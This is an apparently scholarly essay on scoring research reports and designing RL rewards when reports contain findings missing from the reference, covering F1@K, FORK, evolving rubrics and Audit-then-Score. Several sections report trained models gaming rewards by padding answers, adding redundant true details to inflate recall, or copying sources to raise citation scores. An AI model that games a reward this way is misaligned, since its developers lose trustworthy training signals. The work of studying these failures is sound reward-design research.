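Increasing K from 7 to 8 reverses the ranking, and it is hard to say which value is right. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in all the models' answers within a subject area, so the standard depends on which models are compared, and a simple question gets the same K as a difficult one. *HalluLens* (2025) lists two results for GPT-4 Turbo on LongFact, 95.0 with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) compared five training methods and found that the choice of K changed the results more than any method did.

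F1@K also limits how many claims earn credit, but not which ones. Eight trivial facts earn full recall at K = 8, and so does one fact stated eight ways if the extractor doesn't remove duplicates. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating that Biden is a human. The paper also reports that models trained to write obvious or repetitive text could reach over 80% precision without conveying any substantial knowledge.

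Their remedy is to select claims before checking them. The method drops any claim that follows from another selected claim and weights the rest by how surprising they are. To set the weights, it estimates the probability P of each claim given statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "this person exists". The weight is −log P, so a claim that was almost certain gets almost no weight.

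This idea could be adapted to additions by using the reference's findings in place of the obvious statements. A claim that follows from the reference would then earn very little, even if the matcher had failed to recognize it as a restatement. But a surprising claim may be irrelevant, so Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that gives irrelevant claims a weight of 0.

### Half credit for details outside the reference

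In *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to describe videos, using captions from Gemini 3.0 Pro as references. A language model splits each new caption into claims, checks them all against the video, then matches the supported ones to the reference.

A supported claim that matches the reference earns full credit. A supported claim that doesn't match earns half, and an unsupported claim earns nothing. Let M be the number of matched claims, U the number of supported but unmatched ones, N the total number of claims in the caption and R the number of claims in the reference. Then

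precision = (M + 0.5U) ÷ N

recall = (M + 0.5V) ÷ (R + 0.5V).

V equals U, capped at the number of reference claims the caption missed. The reward is 0.7 × precision + 0.3 × recall, minus a penalty for excessive length. The full method calculates precision and recall within each category of visual detail and averages them, but for our two reports we can use a single category and ignore the length penalty.

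Report B has M = 5, U = 4 and N = 10, so its precision is 0.70. It missed three reference findings, so only three of its four true additions count towards recall. Its recall is 6.5 ÷ 9.5, or 0.68. Its reward is 0.70, compared with 0.96 for Report A. Without any additions, B would get 0.89.

So B would still score higher if it deleted all its additions, even the true ones. (Deleting only the false one would give it 0.75.) Precision is an average over all claims, so a claim worth 0.5 lowers any average above 0.5. Half credit therefore still lowers an accurate report's score, but by less than no credit would. With no credit for unmatched claims, B would get 0.54.

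The limit on V is there to prevent padding. Without it, a report with 5 of the 8 reference findings and 40 true but unmatched details would have a recall of 25 ÷ 28, or 0.89, higher than Report A's. With the limit, its recall can't exceed 0.68. Gao and colleagues found that without this limit, the model could inflate its recall by adding correct but redundant details.

A scorer could apply the same limit to the direct bonus. Additions could then make up for missing reference findings but earn no credit beyond that. With c = 1 and f = 1, B would get credit for three of its four additions and match A. The drawback is that a report with all eight reference findings could not earn credit for a ninth, however important, and the best reports are most likely to be in that position.

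In the captioning experiments, the adjusted reward worked better than plain open precision and recall. Accuracy on VCapsBench, which tests whether a caption contains the answers to human-verified questions about the video, rose from 65.1% to 67.8%. F1 on DREAM-1K rose from 38.8 to 41.4. This is weaker evidence, because DREAM-1K compares captions with reference descriptions and so favors a model that learned to stay close to a reference. The adjusted reward changed both the precision and recall formulas, so neither result isolates the effect of half credit.

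*VCap* (2026), another captioning method, does not score most additions. Its judge looks for facts in the reference that the caption omits and for claims in the caption that contradict the reference. It settles contradictions by checking the image, so a caption can correct the reference, which is a good way to handle corrections. But a detail that the reference does not mention is neither an omission nor a contradiction, so the judge can miss it whether it is true or invented.

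### The FORK reward

Rubrics also encourage padding, because a reward that counts how many rubric items an answer satisfies is a form of recall and doesn't penalize extra text. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used such a reward to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions, and the model's answers became almost four times as long. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the trained model answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then answered again, several times.

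Their alternative, FORK, adds a precision term. It works in five steps:

1. A language model divides the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings, headings and other text without content.
2. For each rubric item, a judge identifies the units that help to address it. Each item has one point of credit, which these units share equally.
3. A unit's necessity credit is the sum of its shares. The judge looks at the credits of all the units and sets a threshold, which must be above zero. Units that reach it count as necessary.
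4. The judge separately decides whether each unit is factually correct. One error makes the whole unit incorrect.
5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. Recall is the weighted share of rubric items that the answer satisfies.

The reward combines the two as

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall).

With β = 1 this is the ordinary F1, and a larger β gives more weight to recall.

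As an invented example, suppose the rubric for the coughing question has three equally weighted items. The answer should (1) confirm that allergies can cause a cough, (2) explain postnasal drip and (3) suggest an antihistamine. An answer has four sentences, all correct:

| Sentence | Items addressed | Necessity credit |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies can cause a cough, often through postnasal drip. | 1 and 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 |
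| Mucus runs down the throat and irritates it. | 2 | 0.5 |
| An antihistamine may help. | 3 | 1 |
| Some blood pressure drugs also cause a cough. | none | 0 |

If the judge sets the threshold at 0.5, the first three sentences pass. Precision is 0.75, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.86. Without the last sentence, F1 would be 1. For a patient who has just started taking one of those drugs, the last sentence may be the most useful of the four.

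### What FORK achieved

The researchers trained one model per reward and had GPT-5.4 compare each model's answers with those of the untrained model. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answer. The first four columns of results are for RubricHub-Medical, which also supplied the training questions, and the last is for HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark.

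| Reward | Recall | Precision | Average length | Win rate | HealthBench win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Standard rubric coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The paper's summary compares FORK's win rates, 68.0% on RubricHub-Medical and 74.1% on HealthBench, with much lower ones of 10.6% and 22.1%. The lower figures come from OnlineRubrics, which also rewards coverage but adds new rubric items during training. The standard coverage reward did even worse. FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than those from the standard reward, but recall was about three points lower. With β = 1.25, FORK matched the standard reward's recall, and its answers were still 2.1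 times shorter.

These large differences make a strong case for some kind of precision term, but the case for necessity credit in particular is weaker. A reward based only on a judge's overall preference came close to FORK's win rate, although its recall was lower. A version of FORK in which the judge decides directly whether each unit is necessary had a win rate of 44.0%, compared with FORK's 68.0%. But when GPT-5.4 used different instructions for the comparison, the two win rates were 84.6% and 84.8%.

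### How FORK scores Reports A and B

To apply FORK to our reports, suppose the rubric has eight equally weighted items, one for each reference finding, and every claim is one unit. Report A then scores 0.93. Five of Report B's 10 units match a rubric item, so its precision is 0.5 and its score is 0.56. These are the scores from closed precision.

A unit that addresses no rubric item gets no credit, so it can't reach the threshold, which is above zero, and it lowers precision. FORK does check facts, but the result makes no difference for an addition.

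The outcome is less harsh if the rubric items are broad, such as "discusses obstacles to the sale". Even then, all the sentences about obstacles share one point, so a report that discusses six obstacles earns a sixth of a point for each, and some may fall below the threshold. FORK is harshest on additions when each rubric item contains its own answer, as in *DeepResearch Bench II*.

Ryu and colleagues tested their necessity judgments by removing sentences from 40 answers, starting with those judged unnecessary. Rubric recall hardly fell until they had removed 40% of the sentences. This shows that those sentences weren't needed to satisfy the rubric, but readers may still have needed them, because removing a useful addition wouldn't affect rubric recall either.

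### Readers don't want every true fact

A defender of FORK could reply that most sentences outside the rubric are padding, and that it is worth losing a few discoveries to get answers people want to read. Experiments with rewards for every true claim support the first point.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model to answer factual questions at length, using a reward with three parts. The first is approximately precision. The second is a bonus for detail, λ × log(1 + true claims). The logarithm makes each further claim worth less: with λ = 0.1, going from 5 true claims to 9 adds 0.05, while going from 50 to 54 adds less than 0.01. The third part is a fixed bonus if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. The researchers tried different combinations:

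| Reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and the judge's preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the bonus for detail improved both factual measures but made the answers worse. The model had learned to include true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to explain immigration law instead, and then listed many correct facts about it. A logarithm reduces the reward for this padding, but each true claim still raises the score and lowers the proportion of claims that are wrong.

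When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce this method with a tenth of the training, precision rose only slightly and the number of true claims fell. Their model also included supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies it wrote. Counting such claims as errors lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method in their comparison that wrote long answers.

So findings shouldn't earn a bonus just for being true. But this doesn't justify treating the rubric as a complete list of what is relevant. A judge can tell from the user's question about Leon Wildes alone that facts about immigration law are irrelevant to it.

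### Judging relevance from the question

Some evaluators already judge relevance this way for whole reports. *AgentCPM-Report* (2026) rates relevance against the user's topic and intent, and a report can get the top mark "even when exploring divergent but highly pertinent aspects." A report that strictly follows the user's initial intent and offers no further insight gets the lowest mark on a separate novelty scale.

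To decide how much an addition should count, the scorer has to judge each claim. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label every claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question. The labels don't depend on whether a claim is true, so a false claim can be vital. This is useful because a mistake about the main point should lower the score more than a mistake about a detail.

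FORK could use these labels. A unit would count as necessary if it addressed a rubric item or was vital to the question. If all four of B's true additions were vital, its precision would rise to 0.9 and its score to 0.74, the same as with open precision. This would remove the penalty for the additions but still not reward them, because recall would still depend only on the rubric.

To compute a reward, the scorer could combine the labels with the direct bonus. Suppose a vital claim is worth 1 point, an okay claim 0.5 and a less important one nothing. Suppose also that the five reference findings in Report B are vital, the three it misses are okay, and Report A misses only one of those three. The reference is then worth 6.5 points and A scores 6. B scores 4 after losing one of its 5 points for a vital error, so it needs two vital additions to match A. When every finding had the same value,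 it needed additions worth three findings.

These weights are invented. Wanner and colleagues leave the choice of weights open and suggest that it may depend on the topic and on what users prefer.

The labels also work less well on broad questions. In answers to questions with a single correct answer, about 4 of 22 claims were vital, compared with 11 of 29 for open-ended requests, such as a biography. The researchers then altered the most important fact in each answer. On the single-answer questions, this lowered precision by 24 points among vital claims and 6 points among all claims. On the open-ended ones, the drops were 7 and 5 points. Research questions are mostly open-ended, so a model may label too many additions as vital for the labels to help much.

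A relevance check can also be too strict. Song and colleagues found that the one in SAFE removed claims worth checking. The patient asked only about allergies, so a judge that keeps strictly to the wording of the question would reject the sentence about blood pressure drugs, even though a doctor would probably keep it.

Even with the right weights, GRPO encourages or discourages all of a report's claims together, because it gives the whole report a single reward. If Report B scores below average, training makes all of its claims less likely, including the four true additions. If it scores above average, training also encourages the false one. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes a method that avoids this for answers based on supplied passages. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, it isn't copied, and it isn't vacuous. The method then compares sentences across all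 the answers to a question. In one example, a three-sentence answer earned the full reward although one sentence was copied and another was vacuous. GRPO encouraged all three equally, while the new method encouraged only the third and discouraged the others. By giving credit to verified additions, a developer could use this method to encourage B's true additions and discourage its false one without first deciding whether B is better than A.

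## Revising the reference when a report finds something new

A bonus raises a report's score for an addition but leaves the reference unchanged. The alternative is to add each verified finding to the reference and score every report again. Report B's four true additions lengthen the reference from 8 findings to 12. Report A still contains 7 of them, while Report B now contains 9.

| | Report A | Report B | B without its additions |
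|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 8 findings | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Recall, 12 findings | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| F1 with closed precision, 8 findings | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| F1 with closed precision, 12 findings | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

This reverses the ranking on both measures, and deleting B's additions would now lower its score. Closed precision also works as intended again, because B's only unmatched claim is the false one. Without that claim, B's F1 would be 0.86.

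If a developer trains on recall alone and puts every verified addition from the group on the list, recall on the longer list ranks the reports for a single question exactly as a bonus of c = 1 with no penalty would. Both methods count the true findings in each report, but recall divides the count by 12 and the bonus method divides it by 8. GRPO cancels that difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the two methods give identical adjusted rewards.

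Revising the reference and giving a bonus have different effects on later reports. If a later report contains one of B's four findings, a matcher using the revised reference can credit it without another fact-check. But mistakes also last longer. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts B's false claim. Under a bonus, the next report to make that claim is checked again, which may catch the error. Once the claim is in the reference, every later report that repeats it earns credit, and every report that leaves it out loses recall. Adding a true but irrelevant finding does similar damage, so the standard for adding a finding should be stricter than the standard for giving a bonus.

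Storing the evidence with each finding also helps, because anyone who later doubts an added finding can see why it was added. *DEEPRUBRIC* stores evidence this way for its factual criteria, and the judge sees it next to the criterion.

### Scores from different versions

Scores from different versions of a reference can't be compared directly. Report A's recall fell from 0.875 to 0.58 when the reference was revised, although the report itself did not change. A new report with 8 of the 12 findings would score 0.67, which looks worse than A's old score but is better than A's score on the revised reference.

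Revising a reference can change scores substantially. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) revised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and marked the other 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer was wrong.

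These scores rose because the revision fixed errors, whereas adding findings lowers the recall of any report that lacks them. The uncertain group is still worth copying. Each question in it has a note on why it is uncertain and what expertise might settle it. A benchmark could keep a similar list of additions that a checker can neither confirm nor refute, and leave them out of the scoring.

Huang and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version of the reference they used with every published result. To compare systems over time, researchers can score them all on one frozen version or rescore old reports on a newer one. Rescoring takes fairly little work because the reports already exist and the judge only has to look for the new findings. But a report from January 2025 shouldn't lose recall for missing a court ruling from 2026, so each finding also needs a date.

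The problem should ease as a reference grows. When Wang and colleagues ranked their ten research agents on the questions from only three expert reports per type, the ranking had a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking from the full collection. With ten reports per type, the correlation was 0.95. Random sets of questions of the same size gave 0.89 and 0.97, so part of the instability came from using fewer questions. Additions may therefore reorder the systems quite often at first and only rarely later. But this collection was fixed, and on a fast-moving topic new findings will keep arriving.

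### An advantage for systems that contribute

Suppose a third report, C, contains the same five original findings as B and four true additions, all different from B's. C is slightly better than B, since it has no false claim. But only B's additions are already on the list, so B's recall is 0.75 and C's is 0.42. If the scorer also checks C's additions and adds them, the list grows to 16 findings, and B and C both have a recall of 0.56.

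This problem, which also arises in document pooling, affects existing benchmarks of research reports. *AstaBench* (2025), a suite of tests for scientific agents, includes the computer science questions that Hwang and colleagues studied. A language model wrote the rubrics by merging important points from the reports of ten systems. The same ten systems were then scored on these rubrics.

The researchers measured the advantage by rebuilding the rubrics without each of five systems in turn. Three systems lost 2.5 points on average when their own reports didn't contribute. The other two lost less than a point, which could have been chance. In a separate test with rubrics from only four systems, the average loss was 5 points, so the advantage seems to shrink as more systems contribute.

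A loss like this may be fair. B also loses recall if we remove its four true additions from the list, and it should, because it found them. Some of the 2.5 points may be deserved credit for findings that the other nine systems missed. The rest may come from rubrics that favor a contributor's wording or choice of emphasis. The test can't separate these explanations, and *AstaBench* leaves the cause open.

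The unfairness is clearest for a system that comes later, like the one that wrote Report C. Checking a new report's additions before scoring it would remedy this.

### How Audit-then-Score works

Huang and colleagues use this order in Audit-then-Score, the procedure behind the labels on which they tested DeepFact-Eval. Their benchmark lists claims from research reports, each with a verdict and the reasons for it. The procedure has six steps:

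1. Experts give each claim a verdict, which produces the first version of the benchmark.
2. The model under test, called the challenger, gives its own verdict and reasons for every claim.
3. Where it disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its evidence.
4. An auditor, who can be an expert or another model, compares this evidence with the reasons on file and accepts the change only if the challenger has the better case.
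5. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark.
6. The challenger's original verdicts receive a score against the new version.

Suppose the benchmark has 100 claims and the challenger disagrees with 20 of the verdicts. The challenger scores 80% on the old version. If the auditor accepts 12 of the 20 challenges, the challenger's score rises to 92%, and the other 8 still count as errors.

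Under these rules, an audit can raise the challenger's score but never lower it, because the auditor looks only at verdicts the challenger disputes, and each accepted change turns one of the challenger's errors into a correct answer. A rival that agreed with the old verdict loses a point. A fair comparison therefore requires letting every system challenge the reference, then rescoring them all on the final version.

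### How well experts audit

After judging the claims alone, the specialists audited a general research agent using GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, and then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, each stronger than the last. The researchers didn't tell the specialists how good the agents were, only that both agents and people make mistakes. On the hidden claims with known answers, the specialists' accuracy rose from 60.8% alone to about 80%, then about 85%, and then 90.9% over the three audits.

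Huang and colleagues also traced how an agent's verdict affected the specialists. About 80% of the final verdicts in this breakdown are correct, so the breakdown appears to describe the first audit.

| Specialist alone | Agent | Right after the audit | Wrong after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 44.8% | 0.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 22.4% | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.0% | 11.2% |

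On balance the audits helped the specialists a great deal. A wrong agent misled them on only 2.8% of the claims. This understates how easily they were misled, because the agent was wrong and the specialist was initially right on only 16.1% of the claims. The agent misled the specialist on about one in six of those. When the agent was right and the specialist was wrong, the specialist accepted the correction four times out of five.

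The study had no group that looked at the claims again without an agent's help, so the specialists may have improved just by taking a second look. But if a second look were enough, they should have corrected some of the claims that the agent also got wrong, and they corrected none. Those claims were probably harder than average, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

Most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so a specialist would have scored better just by becoming more suspicious. Only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. The final benchmark's accuracy on ordinary claims may therefore be higher or lower than 90.9%.

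Auditing took much less work than the original labeling. The specialists judged 621 claims at the start, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits. They also became faster, so the audits took only 34.5% of their total time. Auditing only some of the disputes could save more work. In a simulation that used a random half of them in each round, accuracy still reached 85.3%.

Huang and colleagues plan to have agents do most future audits. In their tests, an agent that audited another agent's verdicts did better than that agent had done alone. It made little difference whether the stronger agent was the auditor or the challenger. This suggests that the auditor mainly combines evidence the two already have, so new evidence has to come from better challengers.

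Repeated audits by agents could fit the benchmark to those agents' search habits and style of reasoning. To guard against this, experts will re-audit the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, which is 32 changes for the 621 claims in the test set.

### Using audits to add findings

This procedure revises verdicts on an existing list of claims. Huang and colleagues didn't test using it to add findings to a reference report. In that use, the candidate report would be the challenger, and an agent such as DeepFact-Eval could collect evidence for each proposed addition. The auditor would decide which additions to accept, and the scorer would then rescore every report against the longer list.

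Corrections fit this scheme well. If a candidate contradicts the reference, the auditor can compare the evidence for both claims, as in the original procedure. Additions are harder to judge because the reference usually doesn't record why something was left out. The auditor must decide whether the finding is true, whether it is new, and whether it matters enough that other reports should lose recall for missing it. Experts often disagree about importance, so we can learn little from the study's accuracy figures about how well they would judge it.

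A benchmark could adapt the hidden claims by mixing false, irrelevant and repeated findings into the proposals and measuring how many the auditor accepts. This wouldn't reveal findings that every report missed.

### Rubrics that change during training

Expert audits are too slow for reinforcement learning, where a policy may produce thousands of new reports a day. Shao and colleagues instead have a language model revise the rubric throughout training, a method they call evolving rubrics.

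Before training, a model writes a starting rubric for each question, using search results on that question. These criteria stay in use throughout training. Each time the question comes up, the policy writes eight reports. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the search results they drew on and the current criteria, and can add up to five new criteria. Some reward useful knowledge that a report found and the rubric lacks. Others penalize bad habits, such as copying text from a source to improve the citation score.

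The judge scores all eight reports on the starting rubric, the criteria kept from earlier rounds, and the new criteria. After the policy update, the method discards any added criterion on which every report got the same score. It ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps at most five.

GRPO compares only reports that the judge has scored on the same criteria, so changing the rubric doesn't make rewards unfair within a group. But it makes the average reward a poor measure of progress, because later reports are scored on different criteria from earlier ones.

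Shao and colleagues also trained a policy on the starting rubrics alone. Its average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. They attribute this to the new knowledge that the evolving rubrics capture.

That is plausible, but the comparison also removed the new penalties for undesirable behavior. In a small experiment with one request for a survey paper, some of the policy's answers unexpectedly contained Python code, which became less common after the evolving rubric began to penalize it. Much of the 2-point gain could come from such penalties. However, the benchmarks use their own rubrics or references, so they may not measure the full benefit of reporting something new. The result supports updating rubrics during training, but it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from crediting discoveries.

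### Why a rare discovery may be dropped

If a criterion is worth 1 to a report that meets it and 0 to one that doesn't, and a share p of the reports meet it, the standard deviation of its scores is √(p(1 − p)). For eight reports, this gives:

| Reports that meet the criterion | 1 or 7 | 2 or 6 | 3 or 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Suppose one report in eight finds an important court ruling, and GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for it. If between two and six reports meet each of five other added criteria, the ruling's criterion has the lowest standard deviation, so the method drops it. The judge can also give half marks. A criterion on which four reports get 0.5 and four get 0 has a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the method would drop it before the ruling's criterion.

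The report that found the ruling gets some reward, because the method counts new criteria once before dropping any. If this criterion were the whole reward, the report's adjusted reward would be about +2.6, compared with +1 for each of four reports that meet a criterion the other four miss. But the final training run went through its questions about 14 times. The next time this question comes up, the rubric no longer contains the ruling, and a report that finds it gets no specific credit unless GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again. Even a criterion kept after the first round is dropped later if none of the next eight reports meets it, because they all get the same score on it.

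Ranking criteria this way makes sense for training, since a criterion on which all the reports score the same gives GRPO no training signal. It would be a bad way to maintain a benchmark, because a finding that only one system made may be the most important one to keep.

*MetaRubric* (2026) also revises criteria during training, and it provides some evidence that a rubric that works well as part of this process may not work well when fixed. When the researchers retrained a policy using only the final rubric, it recovered 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains in two comparisons. They suggest that the full method works better because its criteria change as the policy's errors change.

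### Are the new criteria true?

Shao and colleagues don't check new criteria against outside evidence before the criteria affect the rewards. They instruct GPT-4.1 to produce criteria that distinguish good reports from bad ones and don't repeat existing criteria, but not to fact-check them. The search results probably help GPT-4.1 avoid some errors. The judge then receives only the question, the report and the criterion, so if a false claim becomes a criterion, reports earn credit for repeating it.

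Shao and colleagues checked the criteria for accuracy afterwards, using a model with web search. About half of the evolving criteria (52%) stated a specific fact that a report should contain, and these got a perfect factuality score of 1.00. Criteria that a model had written without any search got 0.94. These scores are encouraging, but Shao and colleagues told the checker not to lower the score for claims it couldn't verify, so invented facts too obscure to verify would have passed.

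*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu et al., 2026) screens new criteria before using them. The policy being trained writes both the answers and the criteria, and a frozen copy of it from before training rejects criteria that seem false, redundant or impossible to measure. Three annotators examined the added criteria for 20 medical questions at the end of training. With screening, 4 of 157 criteria (2.55%) conflicted with the facts, compared with 30 of 192 (15.63%) without it.

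Bad criteria also harmed the policy. After training without the screening, it scored 47.81 on a Chinese medical benchmark, compared with 53.75 with the screening and 49.25 before training.

A frozen model is a poor judge of new findings, though, because it can rely only on what it learned before training. For medical questions, it is also instructed to reject criteria that contradict standard guidelines, so it could reject a recent finding that shows a guideline is wrong.

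*EvoRubric* is better at keeping a rare finding once it is on the list. It stores up to ten added criteria per question and removes one only when every answer satisfies it or when newer criteria need the space, so a criterion that one answer in eight satisfies, or none, can stay. Adding a rare finding is harder because the policy proposes four sets of criteria, and only the set whose scores agree most with the others can add to the list. If only one set credits an unusual finding, its scores will probably agree less with the rest.

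Guan and colleagues also compared their method with one that uses GPT-4.1 to write criteria in the style of Shao and colleagues. *EvoRubric* scored 45.13 on HealthBench, compared with 42.25 for the alternative. The comparison tested criteria for medical answers, without the search and citation training that Shao and colleagues use, so it doesn't show which method would work better for research reports. Annotators who compared answers to 50 questions preferred *EvoRubric* overall in 48% of cases and the alternative in 38%, but they preferred the alternative on completeness, by 46% to 36%.

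A developer could combine evolving rubrics with a proper fact-check. Running DeepFact-Eval on up to five new criteria would cost at most about $6 each time a question came up, compared with $371 for checking every addition. It would be cheaper because it would check only the additions that the rubric writer selects. The rest would earn no specific credit if true and no penalty if false.

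## What a trained model learns about reporting something new

A policy never sees the reference, so it can't tell which of its claims the reference lacks. What it learns about reporting something new depends on how much one more claim changes the reward on average.

### One more claim under a fixed reference

Suppose a claim has probability m of matching a reference finding that the report doesn't yet contain. If the report is scored by recall, including the claim raises the expected score by m divided by the number of reference findings. Any claim with some chance of matching is therefore worth including, unless length or search is limited or penalized. A claim that is certain to be outside the reference adds nothing to the score, even without those limits or penalties.

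Under F1 with closed precision, including the claim raises the expected score only if its probability of matching the reference, m, is greater than half the report's current F1. If the report has M matches among N claims and the reference has R findings, adding the claim changes the expected F1 from 2M ÷ (N + R) to 2(M + m) ÷ (N + R + 1), which is an increase only if m is greater than M ÷ (N + R). The threshold is 28% for Report B, which has an F1 of 0.56, and about 47% for Report A, which has an F1 of 0.93.

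If Report A added a finding that was certainly true but absent from the reference, its F1 would fall from 0.93 to 0.875. Adding a doubtful claim that appears in half of all references would raise its F1 slightly on average. As F1 rises, a claim must be more likely to appear in the reference for adding it to help, so a better policy has to keep closer to what a typical reference contains.

GRPO can turn a small difference in reward into a large training signal. Suppose eight rollouts are like Report A, except that one also has the extra true finding. Its reward is only 0.06 lower, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, its adjusted reward is −2.65, while the other seven get +0.38 each. Real rollouts differ in many other ways, so the effect of one addition is usually much harder to detect. But the addition always lowers the reward, and the effect can add up over thousands of questions.

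### One more claim under a fact-check

Now suppose the reward is the direct bonus described earlier, with a credit c for each addition the checker accepts and a penalty f for each one it rejects. If the checker accepts an addition with probability A, and the extra search and length cost k, the addition pays when

A × c > (1 − A) × f + k.

To estimate this, we need to know how often additions are true and how often checkers accept true and false ones. The test set that Huang and colleagues used for DeepFact-Eval gives a rough idea. Of its 621 claims, 120 had planted errors, and 73% of the other 501 were supported. If we count unsupported claims as false, that makes about 366 true claims and 255 false ones.

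DeepFact-Eval accepted 88.2% of the true claims, or about 323. Its precision was 85.7%, so it accepted about 377 claims in total, including about 54 of the 255 false ones (21%). The same calculation gives 18% for SAFE, the checker that relies on search snippets.

If 73% of additions are true, DeepFact-Eval accepts 70% of all additions (0.73 × 0.882 + 0.27 × 0.21). If c and f are both 1 and there are no other penalties, an addition earns 0.70 − 0.30 = +0.40 on average.

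| | DeepFact-Eval | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| True additions accepted | 88% | 41% |
| False additions accepted | 21% | 18% |
| All additions accepted | 70% | 35% |
| Average reward per addition | +0.40 | −0.31 |
| Average reward per true addition | +0.76 | −0.19 |
| Average reward per false addition | −0.58 | −0.64 |

With SAFE, even an addition that is certainly true loses 0.19 on average. A policy trained this way would earn the most reward by reporting no additions, although the developer meant to reward them. The average addition would earn a positive reward only if the penalty were less than about half the credit.

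The published results behind these figures don't fit together perfectly. The earlier estimate from reported accuracy put false acceptances at about 25% and 20%, but using those rates changes the averages only to +0.42 and −0.30. A more serious problem is that the claims came from whole reports rather than from additions. Huang and colleagues also chose claims that were more likely to be wrong, so 73% may be too low for ordinary claims. It could still be too high for additions, which are often newer or more obscure, and checkers may reject more true additions for the same reason. With DeepFact-Eval, the average stays positive if the checker accepts at least 61% of true additions.

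The cost k can also matter. Suppose a policy has one search left. A search for a standard finding has a 30% chance of earning a full point, so it earns 0.30 on average. A search for something new finds an addition half the time, and each addition earns 0.40 on average, so this search earns 0.20 on average. The policy does better by looking for the standard finding, even though additions earn credit.

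### Why a positive average isn't enough

Researchers who study training with unreliable checkers often combine the two error rates into one number, the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, random checking errors multiply the training signal by this number. It is about 0.67 for DeepFact-Eval and 0.23 for SAFE. Since both are above zero, the theory predicts that a policy would learn with either checker, though more slowly with SAFE.

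That prediction applies to tasks such as mathematics, where every rollout must give an answer. If a checker is equally harsh on all of them, the harshness disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But a report can avoid the harshness by leaving an addition out. A policy trained with SAFE could therefore learn to prefer true additions to false ones and still make fewer of both.

The theory also assumes that errors are random, but a checker is probably more likely to accept widely repeated claims than obscure ones. Suppose it accepts 95% of true additions that many web pages repeat, but only 35% of those that appear in a single paper. If 90% of true additions are widely repeated, the checker accepts 89% overall, about the same as DeepFact-Eval. Yet a true addition earns +0.90 on average if it is widely repeated and −0.30 if it comes from a single paper. The policy would learn to report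 widely repeated findings and omit those from a single paper, and the high overall acceptance rate would hide this.

Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that showed a similar pattern. It wrongly rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. The share of wrong answers it caught also fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them grew stronger. The values in the table may therefore change a lot during training.

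### Models trained by a checker that rejects correct answers

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a checker consistently rejects one kind of correct answer. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because a program can always compute the right answer and measure the model's true accuracy. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO.

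The models usually wrote their calculations as displayed equations, using a standard code for mathematical formatting. In one experiment, the checker gave no reward to correct answers that contained this code. In another, it gave no reward to correct answers without it. The researchers then tested the trained models on 500 new sums:

| Checker used in training | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
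| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers with the formatting code | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without the code | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |

When the checker rejected the code, the models stopped using it and then kept improving. They lost some time but almost no accuracy. The main exception among the consistent errors was OLMo, which ended about nine points below normal training when the checker required the code. All of these runs had the same number of steps, so more training might have closed some of that gap.

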